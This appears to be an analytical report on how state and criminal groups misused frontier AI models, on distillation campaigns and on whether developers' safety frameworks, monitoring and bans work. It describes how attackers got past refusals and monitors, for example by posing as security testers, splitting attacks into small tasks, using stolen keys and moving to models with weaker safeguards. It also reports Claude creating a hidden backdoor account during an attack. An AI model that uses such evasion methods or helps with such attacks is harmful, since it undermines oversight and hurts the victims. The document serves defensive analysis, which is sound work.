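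The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques an attacker used correlated about as weakly (0.27).

The clearest statistical marker of high risk was using Claude to move between machines inside a network the attacker had already entered. Only 54 accounts did this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

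Guru and colleagues also conclude that orchestration, which means building software that lets a model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next, separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Their main example is the suspected Chinese operation GTG-1002, which got the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. This conclusion has less support than the finding about movement inside networks, because the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so the study could not count it in the same way.

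The study shows that a developer looking for skilled users would miss many of the dangerous ones. It scores risk rather than affiliation, so it doesn't show whether state hackers are more skilled than criminals. A developer also couldn't identify a government attacker by its use of orchestration, because anyone can now download software that provides much of what GTG-1002 built.

### Students who collected intelligence

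Anthropic calls GTG-10007 a sustained espionage operation but does not name an agency behind it. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, Hunan. Two were undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. It took student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. One line of this research produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month.

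Some of this looks like work for a government. Thirteen AI agents collected public material on a schedule, including pages from American military and government websites, and a related system summarised it in the style of an intelligence report. Anthropic found that the collection matched state intelligence priorities. But the operators' manual intrusions targeted only victims in China. That would be an odd choice for a foreign intelligence service, and Anthropic does not explain the contrast.

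The students may have been practising, or building a record to get hired. The group may have been a contractor with several clients, or may have hoped to find a government buyer later. Chinese security agencies could also have their own reasons to look inside Chinese companies. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right, and press coverage has sometimes simplified the case. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* attributes the operation to two students, but Anthropic identified two students among several operators.

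If GTG-10007 had tried to steal Claude's weights, whether Anthropic's 2025 list covered the group would have depended on who employed it. The list covered criminals, but not the few non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that could build attacks on unknown flaws. GTG-10007 was looking for such flaws, so its abilities alone would not show whether the list covered it. Its status could also change while its methods stayed the same, for example if a student took a job with a government contractor.

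### Borrowed identities

Investigators often start with the account, but it may belong to someone other than the attacker. Customers' software reaches a model using an API key, a kind of password. The developer identifies the customer by this key, so anyone who steals it looks like that customer. Anthropic reports that the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, which mixed the activist's requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

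Resellers create a similar problem. They obtain access to a model, sometimes by fraud, and sell it to people who can't or don't want to open an account. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported a US House committee's finding that Chinese users kept access to American models through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad, even after developers tightened controls.

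One account may therefore represent many people. In the biological case involving a grant application for research on the smallpox family of viruses, Anthropic found that the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Clues such as language, working hours and choice of subject are much less useful when they come from many people. The study of 832 accounts treats each account as one actor, so shared accounts may have affected its results too.

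Developers sometimes see very little of how their models are used. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that customers can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon promises not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with Anthropic. This protects ordinary businesses, but it may also hide signs of misuse from Anthropic.

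Some government-linked users reached Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own Kimi model's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, forwarded requests from someone handling data for an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. Neither user had tried to get access to Claude, so checking who had opened the account would not have identified them.

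Anthropic now asks some users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. This makes it harder to open accounts under false names. Anthropic can use the checks to learn who holds an account, but not who gives that person orders.

### A criminal group after an unreleased model

A group that Anthropic caught trying to access a model before its release wanted money, although such an attempt might seem like the work of a government. Anthropic describes the group, GTG-50020, as a Russian-speaking criminal operation that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or a sale.

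GTG-50020 then turned to the AI industry. It tricked one company's automated testing system into revealing keys for several developers' models, which it used to continue its attacks. In a later campaign it attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen methods, all of which failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from customers and that the group never compromised Anthropic's own systems.

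Success would have let the group use an unreleased model through someone else's access, but would not have given it the model's weights. That is closer to product misuse than to weight theft, although the model was not yet a public product. The case also shows that an attacker's target is weak evidence of a government connection.

### When methods spread

In GTG-1002's attacks, people chose the targets and AI agents did most of the remaining work. By September 2026, Anthropic had found this method in every class of attacker it investigated.

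Criminals could have built similar systems independently, rather than copying a government's, as models got better at long tasks, and public tools saved them much of the effort. Guru and colleagues also saw more users with low or moderate skill asking for help with live operations in the second half of their study. A developer needs much the same defences whether these users copied a government or arrived at the method themselves.

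If a developer's scope clause promises to stop criminals but not governments, that promise becomes harder to keep when criminals adopt a government's methods. The developer can keep its promise even if its defences can't stop a method that only a government uses. Once criminals start using that method, the developer has to stop it to keep the same promise.

A developer can respond by strengthening its defences, so that the exclusion gradually covers fewer methods. If it instead keeps preparing for the criminals it had in mind when it wrote the clause, its defences will fall behind what it promised. Anthropic's 2025 standard partly guarded against this by requiring the company to plan how it would update its view of likely attackers.

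The spread of methods also weakens Google's argument that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. The argument depends on these people being poor hackers. If other AI models make them better at hacking, the risk of theft rises even if Google's security and the model's usefulness stay the same.

However, the approach that reached criminals in 2026 was mostly a way to attack ordinary organisations faster. It did not give them a government's power to intercept communications, protect its hackers from prosecution or place a spy inside a company, so an exclusion for attackers with those powers still distinguishes states from criminals.

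### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how it solves a problem. An attacker can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work or clean up the weaker model's training data.

Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in February 2026 that people who wanted a company's trade secrets used to have to break in, but a customer's access can now be enough to copy some of a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that the copy may gain those abilities without the original's safety measures. It adds that each of the common copying methods also has harmless uses, which makes copying hard to detect.

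In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train its R1 model.

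By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's threat report.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | What the company did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
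| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded some customers' requests and extracted Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning and judge other models' answers |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own customers' past sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure given | No period given | Bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude |
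| MiniMax | No figure given | No period given | Ran a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

The campaigns ran for different lengths of time. DeepSeek's averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba's averaged about 1.6 million if it lasted the full three months, so the daily rates were much closer than the totals.

### Companies or a government?

Anthropic has high confidence that these companies were responsible, but it does not claim that the Chinese government directed them. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Five of the six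 are also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies' claim goes a little further than Anthropic's, but the government could have known about the extraction without ordering it.

Google's evidence, by contrast, points mainly to private companies and researchers. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning using more than 100,000 prompts.

The accused companies have said little in public about the details. Reuters reported in June that Anthropic had accused Alibaba, in a letter, of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, nor did it respond to China's state-run Global Times. The Global Times report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who dismissed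 the accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and said distillation was common throughout the industry. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named in its own list three months later.

China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but it objects to companies using false accounts to distil a competitor's model without permission. The ministry doesn't answer that objection by arguing that distillation is widespread.

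Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers saw no evidence for the American claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report supports the broader accusation against Moonshot, but most of the requests it describes went to Opus, a different model, and the attempt it describes on Fable was by Zhipu. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported at the end of September that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. This second accusation makes the general claim more credible, though outsiders still can't examine either company's account data.

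### How much a copy can do

A distilled model matters for a safety framework if it gains abilities that the framework treats as dangerous. The evidence on whether distilled models gain such abilities is mixed. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lagged well behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with such exploits, so the answers available for copying would contain few good examples.

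Anthropic, however, found in its own research that a distilled model can give people dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Better general reasoning helps with both. The two findings are compatible, since a distilled model could become better at hacking and still be much worse at it than the original.

Safeguards that block dangerous answers can also make a model harder to copy, but an attacker can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities after safeguards disrupted its attempts, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

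CNAS points out that precisely measuring the effect of the copied data would require training the same model twice, once with it and once without. Analysts have neither the Chinese companies' models nor their data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Clauses written for stolen weights

Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, others could still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Limits on how fast data can leave a server don't stop a customer from saving ordinary answers. A standard for weight theft therefore does little to address this risk, whichever attackers it covers.

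Product safeguards aren't well suited to stopping distillation either. A classifier that blocks instructions for biological weapons detects dangerous material, but a distiller mostly wants good code and sound reasoning. Each answer may be harmless even if the collection is valuable. Anthropic has built separate classifiers for distillation, and Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the saved answers less useful for training.

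The frameworks' wording leaves it unclear whether they cover distillation. Google's definition of misuse covers deployed and stolen models. A distiller sends questions to a deployed model and trains a new model on the answers, but any later harm would come from the new model, which was neither deployed by Google nor stolen from it. Under Anthropic's current policy, distillation could count as use of the product if a developer's argument for safety also covers what people later do with the new model.

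The attacker is just as hard to classify. Anthropic's 2025 standard would have covered a theft of Claude's weights by Alibaba as corporate espionage if the company had acted on its own initiative, but not if the Chinese government had ordered the theft. To tell which had happened, Anthropic would need to know what Alibaba and officials had said to each other, which it would be unlikely to learn.

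A government that can use its own country's models may also benefit from whatever they gained through distillation, without attacking an American developer or ordering anyone else to do so. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses a DeepSeek model. This example doesn't show that abilities copied from Claude improved the system.

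### Whether a clause needs to identify the attacker

A defender of scope clauses could reply that the clauses describe an attacker's resources and effort, not nationality. A safe maker can promise that a safe will resist a drill for an hour without knowing who might hold the drill. Similarly, a developer can design its security against a team with a given size, budget and amount of time.

The texts partly support this reading. The 2025 list put some state attacks in scope and some non-state groups out of scope, and RAND's scales grade operations rather than organisations. Anthropic's current policy mostly distinguishes small teams from well-resourced ones, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Anthropic could hire testers with similar skills and resources without deciding which country they represented.

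Defining attackers by their resources and skill works well when affiliations are mixed or identities are borrowed. Alibaba is a well-resourced company whether or not the Chinese government knew what the company was doing. A stolen key hides a user's name, but a developer can still test whether its safeguards would stop a skilled team. Anthropic's recommendation for its highest threshold covers everyone up to the strongest states, so applying it doesn't require separating governments from other attackers.

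However, some of Anthropic's 2025 wording depends on who the attacker works for. An employee with no access to the systems that handle the weights was in scope if a criminal bribed them but out of scope if a state did, even though they would have the same permissions in both cases.

AI also makes it harder to classify attackers by their resources. If a few students using AI agents can match the work of the ten professionals at RAND's third level, they may be able to mount an operation at that level for much less than $1 million. Stolen keys reduce the cost further because someone else pays for the computing. A clause based on resources can still work, but the developer has to keep revising its estimate of what a given budget can buy.

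After a theft, investigators would need to estimate the attackers' effort rather than identify their nationality. They may be able to work out how long the attackers were in the network and which tools they used. But a small group with many AI agents can leave the same traces as a much larger one, so investigators may overestimate its resources. The developer would have a reason to accept the higher estimate, because it may not have promised to stop attackers with that many resources.

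## What a disrupted operation shows about the safeguards

A ban shows that a developer found an operator, and usually that the operator had been getting help from the model until then. To judge the safeguards, a reader needs to know how long the help lasted, what harm the operator did during that time and how many similar operators the developer missed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports contain a good deal about the harm but much less about the timing, and they do not estimate how many operators went unnoticed.

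### From a signal to a ban

An investigation starts with a signal, which may come from an automated classifier, an outsider or the company's own analysts. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application on chikungunya virus. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic's investigators looked further because the research was linked to a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models.

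Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic. OpenAI gave Anthropic a lead about a campaign in Kenya. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations.

GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, was harder to spot from any single request. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't say which system or person noticed it. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, whose investigators look for patterns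 of behaviour because a request to translate text or modify code can be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

Investigators then look for the operator's other accounts. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Investigators may link accounts through a shared proxy server or VPN exit point, or sometimes through evidence from outside the product. In one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The phishing matched the work of Chinese-speaking hackers whom the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described.

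The next step is to work out what the accounts were for. Anthropic often sees an influence operation while the operators are still planning it and writing the material, so it has a chance to act before anyone reads what they wrote. Once the material leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies' data to find out what happened.

The company also has to decide when to ban. Banning accounts immediately limits the harm but may warn the operator before investigators have found the remaining accounts. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them. It tries to trace the proxy services used for distillation, which run thousands of accounts, to an organisation first so that it can act against the whole network. Neither approach guarantees that the operator stays out. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to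 a second pool. The operator of the chikungunya researchers' platform regained access within days.

A ban also does not remove an attacker who is already inside a victim's network. In one of GTG-1002's attacks, Claude created a hidden user account that would let the attackers return without its help. The victim has to find and close such an account, so a quick warning may limit the damage more than the ban does. Anthropic did not report how many of the affected organisations it warned or how soon.

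Finally, the company uses what it has learned to improve detection. After GTG-1002, Anthropic began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. For influence operations, it builds detectors for the operators' characteristic behaviour. These detectors should work best against the same operators when they return, or against others who copy them closely.

### How long the operations ran

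Anthropic has not published enough dates to calculate the time from first misuse to ban for either of the large espionage operations. The table shows what can be established for these two cases and three others. Some of the limits follow from the scope of the September 2026 report, which covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Case | Timing | Known harm or progress by the time of the ban |
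|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | Detected in mid-September 2025; bans during the next ten days; no start date | A handful of break-ins; stolen passwords and sensitive operational data; access probably passed to other teams |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | No date for the start, detection or ban; ban by August 2026 | Email records from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records; registry data on over half a million companies; a drone vision development kit |
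| GTG-24015, Russian state media workers | Active before Moldova's election on 28 September 2025; ban in December 2025 or later | False claims about Moldova's president, spread before the vote |
| GTG-27005, Russian drone freelancers | Began in mid-May 2026; ban by August 2026 | Swarm software tested in simulation and partly on real hardware |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking activist | A month-long campaign in spring 2026 | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

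GTG-1002 must have been active for at least several days, because Claude kept track of its work across sessions spanning multiple days. The ten days that Anthropic reports are its response time after detection, so they do not show how long the group had been active before that.

In a letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote that the case showed what a state-sponsored attacker could do "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly". Anthropic's ten-day investigation may well have been rapid for its size, but it was slow compared with the attack. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract a database. At the slower pace, an account open for all ten days would have had time to complete both steps 24 times in a row. Anthropic does not say whether any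 break-ins happened during its investigation.

Even less is certain about how long GTG-20006 operated. It was active for at least the several days it spent taking apart the stolen drone software. The amount it stole suggests a much longer operation, but volume is a poor guide to duration when AI does much of the work. For example, criminals linked to ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

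In the Moldovan case, Anthropic banned the accounts at least two months after the election that one of the operators had tried to influence. That was too late to protect the vote, but the ban could still prevent later propaganda.

### The three claims in OpenAI's framework

Before OpenAI releases a model with a dangerous capability, its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For malicious users, OpenAI can meet this requirement by addressing every plausible known route to severe harm with one or more of three claims:

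- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, automated systems and human reviewers stop the user before the harm reaches "an unacceptable scale".
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get access will not use the model in a way that risks severe harm.

The second claim is hard to test because OpenAI defines neither an unacceptable scale nor the "acceptable time frame" it requires for enforcement. Monitoring failed in both espionage cases if the limit is a single serious break-in, but it could count as successful under the framework's definition of severe harm, even though an operator had read several ministries' email for months.

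Those cases provide evidence about whether refusals, monitoring and access controls work in practice, and OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on all three. The cases involved Claude, so they cannot prove or disprove OpenAI's claims about its own models. Neither caused any known harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. The table uses OpenAI's claims as a common standard.

| Case | Robustness | Usage monitoring | Trust-based access |
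|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Weakened: a false story and small tasks were enough to get Claude to attack | Supported if only severe harm counts; weakened if break-ins count | Untouched: Anthropic describes no vetting of these users |
| GTG-20006 | Weakened: the group used AI at every stage | Supported only if severe harm is the limit; otherwise weakened more than by GTG-1002, because the thefts were larger | Untouched, for the same reason |
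| Chikungunya research | Supported by the original blocks; weakened by Claude's later editing help | Supported by the investigation; weakened by the operator's return | Weakened: users in countries that Anthropic does not serve kept getting access |
| GTG-50020's attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model | Untouched | Untouched: Anthropic does not credit monitoring with stopping it | Supported: more than a dozen methods failed |
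| Chinese-language phishing accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 | Partly supported: ChatGPT gave them no new offensive capabilities, but it helped with phishing emails and malware | Supported by the bans, though OpenAI gives no start date | Untouched |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of a layered defence. A failure of robustness does not defeat this argument by itself, because monitoring may still stop the user in time. GTG-1002 is a good example of why a developer needs more than one layer, since Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed and Anthropic then found the operation by other means.

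But monitoring cannot replace robustness when the harm happens quickly. A developer that detects misuse can cut short a campaign that grows over several weeks, but it can't take back stolen files or instructions for producing a pathogen. If a single answer contains the dangerous information, the developer has to block that answer, because banning the user the next day achieves little.

### Why the number of bans does not measure detection

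OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. This number shows that its investigators were active, but a reader cannot calculate what share of the misuse they found without also knowing how many operations they missed.

The figures below are invented. In both cases the company bans ten operations.

| Invented case | Operations on the product | Banned | Missed | Share caught |
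|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers, good detection | 11 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Many attackers, poor detection | 200 | 10 | 190 | 5% |

Two companies could publish the same ten case studies of banned attackers even if one had better safeguards than the other. A change in the number of bans from one year to the next would not reveal much about the safeguards either. If bans doubled to 20, the company might have improved its detection, or it might have faced twice as many attackers. If bans fell to five, attackers might have given up or learned to hide.

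The number of published cases is even less informative, because companies choose which ones to describe. OpenAI calls its account of users linked to the Chinese government a selection and a "limited snapshot".

### Estimating what nobody noticed

Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If few do, the lake probably contains many more fish than they have caught. A developer can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many operations it has missed, provided that it has two separate ways of finding them.

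Suppose that classifiers find 20 operations and outside tips identify 15, with six operations on both lists. These figures are also invented. The classifiers found six of the 15 operations in the tips, or 40%. If they found the same share of all operations, then their 20 finds are 40% of the total:

Total ≈ 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two channels together found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different operations. About 21 therefore went unseen, and the company caught roughly 58%.

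The calculation assumes that an operation's chance of appearing on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. This is unlikely to be true of skilled attackers. An operator who uses stolen keys, splits up requests and leaves few traces online may escape both the classifiers and the outside researchers. Suppose there were 40 such operators beyond the 50 in the example, and both channels missed them all. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 90 and the company would have caught only 32%.

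The estimate is too low when both channels are good at finding the same careless operators, because a larger overlap between the two lists makes the estimated total smaller. The method is therefore most likely to leave out state-backed groups with good security.

The estimate will instead be too high if classifiers mostly find biological research and tips mostly concern propaganda, because the lists will have little in common. With so few cases, chance also affects the estimate. An overlap of four would give a total of 75, and eight would give about 38.

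A developer would also have to record carefully how it found each operation. Anthropic began its internal review of the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner. Counting that operation as found by both channels would inflate the overlap and make Anthropic's detection look better than it was. The threat reports state how the company found some operations, but they do not provide the overlapping lists an outsider would need for this calculation.

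### What catching a state says about novices

Some of the most important thresholds in the frameworks concern novices, while many of the users in the threat reports are professionals. A company that caught a state attacker could try to use the report to defend its framework, arguing that it would also catch novices. If a state attacker got through, the company could still reply that its safeguards only had to stop novices.

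A developer that catches state attackers can reasonably infer that it also catches novices if both leave the same traces and novices are worse at hiding them. A classifier that recognises a carefully disguised request for attack code should usually recognise a clumsy one. The inference is much weaker when detection depends on the size of the operation. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests and was detected because its attack was persistent, but a novice who wants help with one weapon may need only a short conversation.

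Suppose, for example, that each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm. A state group that makes 1,000 harmful requests will almost certainly set off at least one, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is more than 99.9%. For a novice who makes 20, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The same monitoring would catch nearly every such group but miss about four out of five such novices.

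The state attackers that a company catches may be unusually careless. The Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. Journalists and security firms also track known state groups, so a company may get outside help that it would not get with an unknown individual. Stopping hackers is also weak evidence that a developer can stop biological misuse, for which it relies on different classifiers.

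If a developer claims only that a safeguard stops novices, a state getting past it does not disprove the claim when the state succeeded because of something a novice lacks. Anthropic's cases on venoms and toxins come close to this, since state-supported scientists were designing new compounds. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so it let most of this work through by design. The cases therefore do not suggest that a novice could get help with a known weapon. The risk from experts remains, and Anthropic concludes that only "trusted user programs" can make the most advanced biological capabilities safe to offer.

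The same reply fails when the method is cheap and easy to copy. GTG-1002's operators pretended to be security testers, which does not take a government's budget. An Iranian hacker whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006 used free accounts to build malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the hacker split the job into smaller sessions. A novice could try this too, although dividing up a project and reassembling it takes some understanding of how it works.

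Both arguments assume that states are harder to deal with than novices. This is usually true of refusals, because a skilled attacker is better at getting around them, but it is less often true of monitoring, because a large operation gives the developer more chances to notice it. A company that has caught a hundred state campaigns may therefore know little about how often it misses a single person asking a few dangerous questions.

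### When monitoring provides its own evidence

OpenAI's framework lists examples of evidence that could support each of its three claims. For robustness, one example is the number of jailbreaks that monitoring and reports have revealed in earlier releases. For usage monitoring, OpenAI could use the past performance of its human review teams. For trust-based access, it could release a model to gradually larger groups, with "careful monitoring to detect instances of abuse".

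Monitoring contributes to the evidence in all three cases. If it misses a certain kind of misuse, the model will seem more robust, the monitoring more effective and the users more trustworthy than they are.

Suppose that users jailbreak a model 100 times in one year and the monitors detect ten of those cases. The next year there are again 100 jailbreaks, but attackers have learned to avoid the monitors, which detect only five. The company's records would show half as many jailbreaks, even though the model was no more robust and the monitoring had become worse. A company with only its own detections to go on could not tell whether jailbreaks had become rarer or its monitors were missing more of them.

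Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models. Strong safeguards may have kept hackers away, and Zhipu's decision to give up on copying Fable's hacking abilities supports this explanation. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if its monitoring had missed the hackers.

Monitoring is especially limited when business customers use services with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store what they send or receive. This protects confidential information but leaves investigators with little to examine afterwards. The platform used by the chikungunya researchers relied on such a service to hide its content. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention,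 as well as checks on users and their institutions.

OpenAI also lists tests that at least partly avoid the blind spot. Testers can deliberately misuse a model and check whether the monitors flag the misuse. Because the testers know what they did, the company can measure recall, the share of real misuse that the monitors flag. It can also measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. If testers ran 50 operations and the monitors flagged 40, recall would be 80%. Another test measures how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak.

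Such tests are much better evidence than a list of bans, but they cover only the methods that the testers think of. A safeguard that catches 80% of hired testers' attempts could catch far fewer by an intelligence service that has studied the product for months. OpenAI presents the tests as examples and does not commit to using any particular one.

Undetected misuse can also delay fixes to the safeguards. OpenAI promises to review them if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. An operation that OpenAI doesn't detect provides no such evidence unless a victim, a security firm or another outsider reveals it.

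### What outsiders have been able to check

Outside researchers have confirmed parts of several cases from 2025 and 2026. Proofpoint's and Volexity's findings on the phishing accounts overlapped with OpenAI's. The security firm Trellix had described activity similar to that of a group of Korean-language ChatGPT users who were developing malware. Microsoft had described one of GTG-20006's methods before Anthropic published its report. This outside evidence makes it much less likely that the AI developers misunderstood or exaggerated the activity.

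Outsiders have also corrected a company's assessment. OpenAI had rated a Russian influence operation called Stop News at Category Three on the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI revised its rating as a result.

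None of these comparisons measures how much misuse the companies miss, because each starts with an operation that someone has already found. The study of 832 banned Claude accounts by Guru and colleagues has the same limitation: it can show how banned users differ from one another, but it includes no accounts that escaped detection. The House committee's favourable description of Anthropic's response is not an independent measurement either, since the committee relied on Anthropic's report and press coverage of it. Tests of how often a model refuses harmful requests come from outside the monitoring system, but they measure the model's robustness, not how much misuse goes undetected.

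A developer could better estimate its detection rate by checking operations discovered by outsiders against its own records. For example, if security firms exposed 30 operations that had used its model, and the developer had already flagged 12 of them, it would have caught 40% of that group on its own. This figure would still leave out operations that the security firms missed. To make it meaningful, the developer would also have to publish when each operation began and when it was first flagged, which Anthropic did not do for GTG-1002 or GTG-20006.

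In its framework, OpenAI says it will work with third parties to test its safeguards if it decides that a release warrants such testing and "high quality third-party testing is available". The framework does not require the testers to examine how OpenAI monitors misuse.

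## How threat findings reach safeguards and release decisions

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules under which misuse of their products can change how they assess or protect a model. Anthropic has also improved its detection of hacking, partly because of the Chinese espionage operation GTG-1002. State misuse has had a less visible influence on release decisions. When Anthropic and OpenAI held back or slowed the release of their strongest models in 2026, they mainly cited what the models could do, or what their own AI agents had done without permission.

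### Clauses on learning from incidents

Before Google releases a model that has reached one of its capability levels, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may weigh "the historical incidence and severity of related events", among other factors. Safeguards have to be stronger if the data suggest that many people will try to misuse the model, and can be weaker if few will. For its critical levels, Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. It may revise the safety case after an incident, and an internal governance body reviews any material change.

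A rise in state hacking through Gemini could therefore lead Google to strengthen its safeguards. Relaxing them because few cases were counted would be riskier, since the count depends on how many operations Google's own investigators find. OpenAI acknowledges a related limit in its Preparedness Framework, which calls past experience an important source of information about existing risks but says that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before they have ever happened.

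The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to a review when it has reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working. Such evidence might come from "post-deployment threat intelligence monitoring", which OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, lists among the ways the company finds out whether a model needs more protection. OpenAI also records why it accepts a model's risks and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning.

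For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI updates its Model Report, which contains its risk assessment results, if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, a riskier use of the model and a serious incident. A government getting past the product's safeguards might count as a serious incident, although OpenAI does not mention that case. OpenAI also reviews its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year and can take account of incidents elsewhere in the industry, so a state operation that used Claude could influence OpenAI's rules as well as Anthropic's.

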